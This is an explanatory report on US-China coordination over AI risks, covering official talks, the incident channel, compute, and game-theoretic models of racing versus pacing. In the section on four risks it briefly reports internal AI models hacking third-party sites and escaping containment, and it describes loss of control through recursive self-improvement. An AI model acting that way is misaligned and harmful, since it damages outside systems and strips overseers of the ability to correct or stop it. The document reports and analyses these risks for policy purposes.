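# US-China coordination on long-run AI risks: the proposals and their feasibility

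## What the United States and China would coordinate on

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government treats AI as central to its contest with the other. Their coordination on AI risk includes talks between officials, the few commitments their leaders have made, and many more proposals from outside experts. The central question is whether the two rivals can jointly limit dangers that neither can remove alone. Congress can regulate a laboratory in San Francisco but not one in Hangzhou, and a bad enough accident at either could do damage in both countries.

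Official coordination is still limited. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments also plan to share methods of testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

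Experts disagree about how much further the two countries could go. Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a qualified yes to whether such rivals can reduce AI risk together in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), but thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wants officials to start talking about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the strongest models under agreed rules so that safety work can keep up.

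### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer starts with a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In training, computers feed the network text, code and images, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters to reduce that error. Further training on human judgements and on tasks with checkable answers teaches the network to follow instructions and carry out long assignments. The developer then tests the model and either releases it or keeps it for internal use.

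All this takes compute, which means both the chips and data centres that train and run AI and the amount of calculation they deliver. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training data. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of data would therefore take 6 × 1 trillion × 50 trillion, or 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and finish in about 87 days. With half the chips, the run would take nearly six months. How fast a model can be trained therefore depends on the chips and on the buildings and electricity that keep them running.

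Research labour also matters, because better methods get more capability from the same FLOP. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists data and model architecture alongside training compute as the things that track a model's capabilities. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recounts how DeepSeek's researchers made efficient use of the few chips they had, and how their R1 model beat several top US models with a fraction of the compute. A limit on FLOP alone will therefore permit stronger models as methods improve.

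### The laboratories and the two governments

Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build the US frontier models. The leading companies mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI mostly publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This difference affects what each side could promise, because a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers if it finds a fault, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026.

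Washington's main instrument against Chinese AI is export controls, which restrict the sale or remote use of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and some models. The current series of controls began in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay sharply critical of the policy, traces it to the idea that compute is a choke point, so whoever controls the chips can slow a rival's AI. The essay objects that the Chinese companies at the frontier are civilian firms with little or no connection to the military, and that shutting China out leaves no route to safety rules that the whole world would accept. Supporters of the controls fear that Beijing could turn a civilian lead to military use, which the firms' civilian ownership today does not rule out.

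The two governments regulate AI differently at home. Chinese regulators require companies to register and test their models, under what Sheehan calls the world's most extensive and detailed AI rules. The United States has relied on voluntary arrangements. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Center for American Progress argues that, in practice, the administration has since built a secret licensing system for US frontier models while exempting Chinese open-weight ones.

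Much of the contact between the two countries takes place outside formal government channels. In Track II dialogues, experts talk without representing their states. In Track 1.5 dialogues, officials also take part. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, Camp and Bachman (2025) argue for including more scientists in both, since diplomats alone may miss the technical problems.

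In US government documents, "super intelligence" now means AI in general. AI developers typically use the term for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in new documents, and gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Meanwhile, the existing legal definition of AI applies. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, gives it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. That definition covers even a spam filter. The new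 government talks, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and Beijing calls the AI Dialogue, are therefore about AI in general.

### Four risks

Automated AI research is AI research and engineering that AI systems do with little human work. For example, a model might propose changes to a laboratory's training method, run the experiments overnight and keep whatever scores best, while the engineers read a summary in the morning. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), the resulting model is more capable and does the same job for its own successor, and the cycle repeats. The danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Each round of RSI could leave people less time to examine the previous one.

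The Center for American Progress reports that one leading laboratory has said the automation of AI research is already under way, and that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies have signed an open letter urging Washington to back international efforts to pace it. Developers have also failed to contain their models. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked third-party sites. Both companies paused training on new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. These were containment failures, not runaway research, but a model that could both break out of a test and write its successor's training code would be more worrying than a model that could do only one of these.

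Race-driven spending on compute is money that a company or government spends mainly because its rival is doing so. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House says the country is in a race it intends to win, and presents a July 2025 order speeding up federal permits for data centres as part of that effort. An article in Lawfare, a national-security law publication, calls the compute and energy costs of frontier development "immense" and suggests that states might eventually have to invest. Plenty of this building would go ahead without a rival because customers pay for the results, though it is hard to say how much. But when both sides are building because of the race, they can each double their chips without either gaining on the other.

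A biased AI system systematically treats some people or viewpoints unfairly. For example, a hiring tool trained on a firm's past decisions might mark women down because the firm used to. Governments also use the word for politics, so the United States and China could both promise to fight bias and mean nearly opposite things. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against ideological bias in the government's own AI tools, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*. China's early AI rules aimed to keep AI from disrupting the state's existing controls on information, according to Sheehan.

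Unequal access means that some countries, companies or people can use strong AI and others can't. In 2026 the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and took them off the market for weeks, according to the Center for American Progress. The 30 days of early access under the June order could create a smaller gap in access. A US power company in the scheme could use a new model to find and fix flaws in its software before attackers had the model, while a power company in Kenya would have to wait.

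### Where a second country makes a difference

A rival's cooperation is worth bargaining for when harm that starts in its territory can spread to one's own, or when holding back alone would mean falling behind it. Loss of control over AI meets both conditions. An AI system that attacks computer networks can reach any country with an internet connection, and a laboratory that slows down to prevent this may fall behind a foreign competitor. Misuse by third parties also crosses borders, since a criminal group can download an open-weight model in one country and use it to attack hospitals in another. The Center for American Progress suspects that Beijing worries less about its own laboratories than about an American one rushing out a model under pressure from investors. This is a plausible guess about Chinese thinking and, if correct, would give Beijing a selfish reason to talk.

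Spending on compute fits only the second case, because the waste falls on the spender's own taxpayers and shareholders, but a government that cut back alone would fear losing its position. Bias mostly fits neither case, since US regulators can deal with an unfair hiring tool whatever China does, and can also set conditions for imported systems. Access is mixed. Each government can spread AI more evenly among its own citizens, and the United States could loosen its export controls without a treaty, but poorer countries depend on what both powers choose to share.

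In April 2025 Camp and Bachman named bias, accountability, autonomy and privacy as subjects for joint work. The AI race has since narrowed the common ground. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* argues that preventing bias and protecting privacy matter less if winning comes first, and that US safety work has shrunk towards cybersecurity and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Officials recognise that catastrophe is possible in both fields. The remaining subjects are roughly the dangers that cross borders anyway.

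A deal between the United States and China may reduce AI risks only modestly. Sheehan expects each country to make the most important decisions on its own, out of national self-interest. The think tank IFP likewise directs much of its advice on automated AI research at the US government. It recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, and better intelligence on foreign AI development. A deal with China could add early warning and a clearer view of Chinese precautions. It might also relieve some of the pressure to race, though that would be harder to achieve.

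### Five forms of joint action

Joint action can ask very little of the two governments or a great deal. The table runs from the weakest form to the strongest.

| Form | What each side does | Example | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning each other | Tells the other quickly about a serious AI incident | The incident channel | Official agreement to set it up |
| Exchanging know-how | Shares ways of testing models and keeping them under control | Sharing of testing methods through the SI Dialogue | Official plan |
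| Parallel domestic rules | Regulates its own laboratories for its own reasons and lets the other see how | "AI safety in parallel" | Expert proposal; each country has some rules already |
| Reciprocal limits | Accepts a limit on condition that the other does too | A shared ceiling on the FLOP of a training run | Expert proposal |
| Joint institutions | Puts money, staff or authority into a common body | A US-Chinese AI laboratory | Expert proposal |

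Reciprocal limits require much more of the two countries than parallel rules do. Sheehan uses the term "AI safety in parallel" for an arrangement in which each country makes its own systems safer whatever the other does, with enough contact to learn from each other. If China dropped one of its testing rules, the United States would still have its own reasons to test. Under a reciprocal limit, a side that cheats gains an advantage over a side that complies, so both need verification, a way to check that the other is keeping the agreement without having to trust it.

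In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons, as Camp and Bachman recount. This is the closest the two countries have come to an official reciprocal limit, but it does not restrict frontier AI development.

The Lawfare proposal goes further and calls for a joint institution. Both governments would channel their AI investments into a shared laboratory called OpenSeek, which would build one base model and then tailor a version for each country. Each side could watch the other's work from inside the laboratory, but would give up a separate lead.

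Weaker forms of coordination are not always easier. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) rates research on verification and work on common protocols as less challenging for rivals than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations of models. Joint evaluations are difficult, even though they resemble a simple exchange of know-how, because a good test for a dangerous ability can reveal how to build it. Sheehan also says the line between testing for such an ability and revealing how to build it is fine in places.

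Even advocates of pacing have started with less demanding forms of coordination. The Center for American Progress called for the September 2026 talks to produce an "AI red phone", a working group, a joint declaration in favour of publishing research on alignment and control, and a statement by the two presidents. It also called for a definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, as distinct from commercial competition. A shared definition would be a step towards reciprocal limits, because two governments can't agree to slow down in response to a danger until they agree on what counts as one.

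## Why rivals might hold back together, and why they might not

If the United States and China both accept a limit, each is exposed if the other cheats. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the AI company employees who petitioned for slower development in July 2026 said competitive pressure kept any one laboratory from slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither defected. If the race between the two countries has that form, each government has very little reason to keep a promise to hold back. But the race may not have that form. Under slightly different assumptions, governments that are just as selfish would each want to hold back as long as the other did.

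### The same race at two levels of risk

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. Each government chooses to race or to pace. If there is no catastrophe, a government that races alone gets 100 and the other gets 0, while two that make the same choice get 50 each. A catastrophe leaves each side with −200 instead. Its probability is zero if both pace, q if only one races and p if both race.

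Suppose q is 0.05 and p is 0.1. A government that races alone can expect 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200, or 85. The same arithmetic gives the other entries in the table, which also covers a more dangerous case where q is 0.2 and p is 0.3.

| Risk | Own choice | If the rival paces | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (q = 0.05, p = 0.1) | Pace | 50 | −10 |
| Low | Race | 85 | 25 |
| High (q = 0.2, p = 0.3) | Pace | 50 | −40 |
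| High | Race | 40 | −25 |

When the risk is low, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 25 each, when they could have had 50 each by holding back together.

When the risk is high, each side does best to pace if the other paces (a payoff of 50 rather than 40), and still does best to race if the other races (−25 rather than −40). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer together or a hare each on their own. It has two Nash equilibria, or outcomes in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Both sides prefer the one in which they both pace.

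In a stag hunt, neither side has to threaten the other, but each needs to be fairly confident that the other will pace. If a government thinks its rival will pace with probability t, pacing is worth 50t − 40(1 − t) and racing is worth 40t − 25(1 − t), so pacing is better only when t is above 0.6. A government that saw an even chance of cheating would race, even though it would prefer that both paced.

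### What moves a real case from one game to the other

Belief in the risk matters most in this example. The dilemma turns into a stag hunt once q passes one in six, because racing alone is then worth less than pacing together. A 2026 forum essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a similar calculation to put the switch at a 10% chance of catastrophe if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, or at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more.

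However, company heads don't make national policy, and one worried government is not enough to make both hold back. If Washington believed the high-risk numbers and Beijing the low-risk ones, Beijing would race whatever Washington did, and Washington would foresee this and race too.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter racing at all. The illustrative game shows how this could be true. Suppose the rival is certain to race, and the danger is the same whether one side races or two, so that p equals q. The expected loss from catastrophe is then the same for both choices, so only the prize affects the decision. This argument is hard to fault if the rival will race regardless. It is weaker if two hurried laboratories are more dangerous than one, or if one government's restraint might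 persuade the other to slow down.

A bigger prize has the opposite effect. In the high-risk case, raising the sole winner's prize from 100 to anything above 112.5 brings the dilemma back, so the stag hunt is fragile. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, think beating the other side brings little real gain, because one country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another from using it. That fits a translation tool better than a military advantage, which is valuable because the rival lacks it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that the winner would gain one, but argue that this makes racing more dangerous, since a state about to lose everything might go to war first. They call the result a trust dilemma, which is roughly a stag hunt.

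Fear of losing has a different effect from hope of winning. Suppose that in the high-risk case the side left behind gets −50 instead of 0, because the winner dominates it. Pacing is still the best reply to pacing, but each side now needs to be about 85% confident that the other will pace, up from 60%. Two governments that fear each other could therefore both want a deal but lack strong enough evidence that the other would keep it.

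When one country is ahead, the other is harder to persuade to pace. If pacing together froze an American lead, so that the United States got 80 and China got 20, the United States would agree to pace at the high-risk numbers, but China would not, because it would get 40 by racing alone. Compensation, such as access to chips or models, might make up the difference.

Finally, the best choice depends on whether a lead lasts. If the follower soon copies most of what the leader has done, the sole racer might end up with 60 and the other side with 40. Even at the low-risk numbers, racing alone would then be worth 47, less than the 50 from pacing together. Pacing while the rival races would be worth 28, more than the 25 from racing too. Each government would then do better to pace, whatever its rival does.

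Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, think most leads in AI are short-lived. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. But competitors learned from the release that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Companies also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, which depend on factories and skills that nobody has written down.

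They also concede that recursive self-improvement might make a lead in AI last, though they expect diminishing returns and electricity shortages to let rivals catch up. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues instead that a lead compounds, because more compute allows more experiments, which produce better methods, and models do more of the research themselves. The disagreement is about the rate of return on automated research, which could determine which of the two games the rivals are playing.

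### What the formal models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model of an AI race, in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

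In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where e is enmity. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team, one of n, would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, teams choose complete safety. More enmity or more teams means fewer precautions. A higher μ means more precautions, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

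The surprising result is about information. For two teams and μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

In both columns, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity level, e, so a team tied for first takes no precautions. But when enmity is one half, this full openness is safer than each team knowing only its own capability, because the winner then takes risks only in a close race.

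This seems to count against two governments telling each other how their laboratories are doing, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model each team chooses only once and can't see and respond to what the others do. Openness looks much better in newer models that allow a response.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm sets its speed of development between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is below the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and the risk rises or stays the same as that gap grows. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

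If both firms start with capabilities level with current safety knowledge, the outcome depends on the effective risk of racing. When that risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms prefer to race and can't sustain permanent pacing. When it is above (1 − g)α, all-out racing is not an equilibrium. Between the two limits, either pacing or racing can be sustained, as in the stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both limits, so it makes pacing easier to sustain as well as making the technology safer.

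None of the three cases is a true prisoner's dilemma, because each firm sees the other's speed and can respond at once. Secrecy brings the dilemma back, because a firm that can hide its internal models for a time L before releasing them can cheat and build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices. With g = 0.5 and a six-month delay, that lead equals three months of progress at racing speed. In the middle range of risk, pacing can collapse if the delay is too long, even though both firms would still prefer pacing to racing.

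Armstrong and colleagues show the danger of knowing how strong a rival is. For an agreement, it matters more to know whether the rival is keeping its word, and Fudenberg and Koh show the value of knowing this. But it is hard to find out whether a rival is keeping its word without also learning something about its strength.

Rivals have less reason to break an agreement if the other side would notice quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares keeping an agreement, which it values at 1, with breaking it and trying to win. With quick detection, the first to defect has about an even chance of winning. If winning is worth 2 and losing is worth 0, defection has an expected value of 1 before counting the risk of catastrophe. Any such risk makes defection worse than keeping the agreement. A defector who stays hidden for a year may have much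 better odds of winning.

But in an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Each firm decides when to stop for good, without being sure that its rival would ever stop. When trust is low enough, neither ever stops, however good the monitoring.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the think tank RAND, models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The first country to build it gets A and the second gets B. A cautious country facing a hasty one comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country is hasty, both lose c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than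 c, and in a stag hunt if it is smaller. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt as c rises past 20.

The RAND model also shows why the time for cooperation may be short. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate because each can punish the other's cheating in the next round. But AGI would end the game. The threat of punishment can deter cheating if both countries think AGI is still far off and careful development is reasonably rewarding in the meantime. The threat is weaker if either country thinks AGI could arrive next year, because there may be no next round.

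### Is it better to be level or ahead?

*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the closer the two countries are in AI, the more reason they have to call off the race. It imagines a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should probably run, but if both runners are at the starting line, they should agree to cancel. Similarly, when the countries are near parity, each has a serious chance of being dominated, so a country that fears this more than it wants to dominate should prefer the status quo.

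Another argument is that if each further step ahead is worth more than the last, it makes sense to push hardest when already winning. The first steps away from a tie are then worth the least, and a rival can easily match them.

The footrace analogy assumes that the runners can call off the race and keep it called off. In the low-risk game above, the two sides are exactly level and both would prefer to cancel, but each still gains by running. The argument about effort also depends on how the prize is awarded. If the whole prize goes to whoever crosses some threshold first, by any margin, a little extra effort matters most when the two are tied.

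Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this second kind of contest in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two states choose to race or pause on the way to superintelligence, here in the older sense of AI far beyond human abilities. They write that the temptation to race is strongest when the states are closely matched. Their formulas give a more mixed picture, at least when the winner takes everything and the states are fairly sure who is stronger. If the states are exactly equal, both would keep to a mutual pause once the harm from losing control exceeds about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If one state has a 73% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it would keep to the pause at only 0.4 times that value, but the weaker state would need 2.8 times.

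A lead therefore makes the leader more willing to hold back and the follower less willing, as in the 80–20 split above. A lead still helps if the danger is extreme. At parity, neither state would pause against a racing rival until the cost reached about 8.9, whereas the stronger state with the 73% chance would pause at 4.3.

The opposing case for keeping a large American lead is that it would give the leader more room for caution. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It says a close race pressures companies to release models without prudent testing and makes governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also expects safety talks with China to go best if the United States has a large lead. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants to restrain, so it has a commercial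 interest in this conclusion. Still, Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of the argument, since the leader in it takes more precautions as its lead grows, provided everyone knows who is ahead and by how much.

The leading country could also take some precautions without any agreement and still stay ahead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay from 2025, estimated that the US had about ten times as much compute as China, equivalent to a lead of one or two years. It estimated that the safety rules then under discussion would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training, which would cut the tenfold advantage to about 9.8. This is a good answer to the claim that any regulation would make the US lose to China, but it doesn't cover a long pause, which would reduce the lead far more.

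I find nothing in the case for a lead that would make its holder spend the spare months on safety.

It could just as easily use them to get further ahead. The lead may also be temporary. AI Frontiers argues that export controls only delay China's development of very powerful AI, and that Beijing could build a data centre of five or ten gigawatts much faster than the United States if it came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule. On that view, the United States has the most bargaining power now and should use it before China catches up.

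### How large the gap is

Published estimates put American models months ahead of Chinese ones, though imprecisely. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that US frontier models were at least several months ahead of the top Chinese models, but called such estimates uncertain. A year earlier, AI Frontiers reported that Chinese models tended to match the best American ones some months later, and that the gap had narrowed.

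Outsiders can compare only the models they have access to. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs seem to be starting to keep their best models to themselves. American labs also have unreleased models, and these unreleased models matter most for automated AI research. The true gap could be larger or smaller than published estimates.

Comparisons of American and Chinese models don't measure how much computing power each country has or how widely it uses its models. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. The 2025 essay on safety rules describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China accepts a lag of a year or two in models and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. A government with that plan might not see itself as losing the race, and might not concede much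 for a truce.

On models, the two countries seem fairly close to the parity that Goldstein and Salib had in mind, and short of the lead that Anthropic wants. On compute they are far apart. An American pause of a few months would not necessarily bring China level. The effect would depend on whether Chinese laboratories keep up mainly by copying or through their own research, which benchmark scores can't show. If they mainly copy, a pause would leave them with less to copy, but if they rely on their own research, they could draw level or pull ahead.

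## The official talks and the incident channel

No official meeting between the United States and China has produced a pause or any other limit on frontier AI development. The two governments have agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, and that they should keep talking about AI and set up the incident channel. They have published almost nothing about how the channel would work.

### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

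The first US-China government talks devoted to AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to hold them. The US sent technology specialists, led by Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese side was led by Yang Tao, a diplomat who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to US restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

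Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this commitment. It specifies one decision and who must control it, which makes it more precise than anything the two countries have jointly published on AI since. It also required little of either leader, because neither is known to have wanted to hand that decision to software and neither offered the other a way to verify compliance.

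Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 achieved less on AI than many had expected. AI safety was one of the major issues surrounding the trip, according to DigiChina's forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful, and thought the meeting had helped move talks on AI into a more pragmatic framework. In July, Reuters reported that the governments were planning an AI dialogue. Chinese state media and commentators took this as a sign that Washington feared it was losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026).

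### What the two sides published in September

On 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi met in Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held talks in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and no mention of warnings. By the next day, Beijing had not said whether it accepted the idea (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks.

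In public, the leaders did not sound close to an agreement. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain "always under human control". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, quotes both remarks and notes that the private diplomacy had gone further than Trump's public position.

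Each government then published its own list of results, and the two lists are similar but not identical. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's lines on AI, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
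| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The line | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list doesn't mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless while both terms cover the same systems, but if Washington later gave its term a narrower legal meaning, Beijing could count something as an incident when Washington did not.

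The wording the two lists share may matter more. Bessent had proposed a *notification* mechanism, but five days later both governments announced a *communication* channel, and neither list includes a promise to warn the other side. A notification mechanism suggests that each side is expected to tell the other about an incident, while a communication channel could be optional to use.

China also claimed an agreement that does not appear in either government's lines on AI. In China's account of the summit, Xi told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi later said both leaders had agreed on this, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

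The two governments then described different agendas. On 23 October Wang called for joint discussion of "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described a narrower dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing models and of keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

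### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had tightened its chip restrictions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on AI safety, based on an NBC interview with Trump. He said that both leaders were interested in the subject and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

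In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump names super intelligence as an area for cooperation, after farm products and energy. The Chinese account does not mention guardrails, so the "minimum guardrails" are best understood as Trump's description of a shared feeling. Neither side has said what the guardrails would require it to do.

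Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he said that AI should not act autonomously in *major* military actions, and that no major operation should be *launched* without human involvement. These are three different rules. The first would cover even a ship's automatic gun firing at an incoming missile, while the last would allow a commander to approve an operation and then leave software to choose the targets.

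Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention military decisions, so only one government has reported this understanding. It is also weaker than the Lima statement in one respect, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. But it would cover far more than nuclear weapons, including the drones and targeting systems that armed forces are more tempted to automate. A text that both sides published would be useful even if neither could verify compliance, because officers on each side could cite it when someone proposed taking people out of the process.

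It is unclear whether the Dialogue promised for November took place as a separate meeting. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had announced no separate date, according to EconoTimes, and IANS took the promise to refer to the summit itself. If IANS is right, the exchange was one item in a conversation that also covered tariffs, Taiwan and Iran. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the trade truce as the unfinished business for that meeting.

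### What is public about the incident channel

The designers of a warning line have to decide what triggers a message, who is at each end, what the message contains, how fast it goes out and what the receiver does with it. The two governments may have settled some of this privately, but nearly all public information about the channel comes from American officials.

| Question | Public | Undecided or unpublished |
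|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message? | A "serious" incident involving one of the sender's own models | How serious, and whether near misses count |
| Who sends and receives it? | The two governments, directly | Which offices, and whether someone is on duty at night |
| What does it contain? | Nothing | Everything |
| How soon does it go? | Promptly | The number of hours, and when the clock starts |
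| What does the receiver do next? | Nothing | Whether it must reply, share evidence or hold off retaliating |

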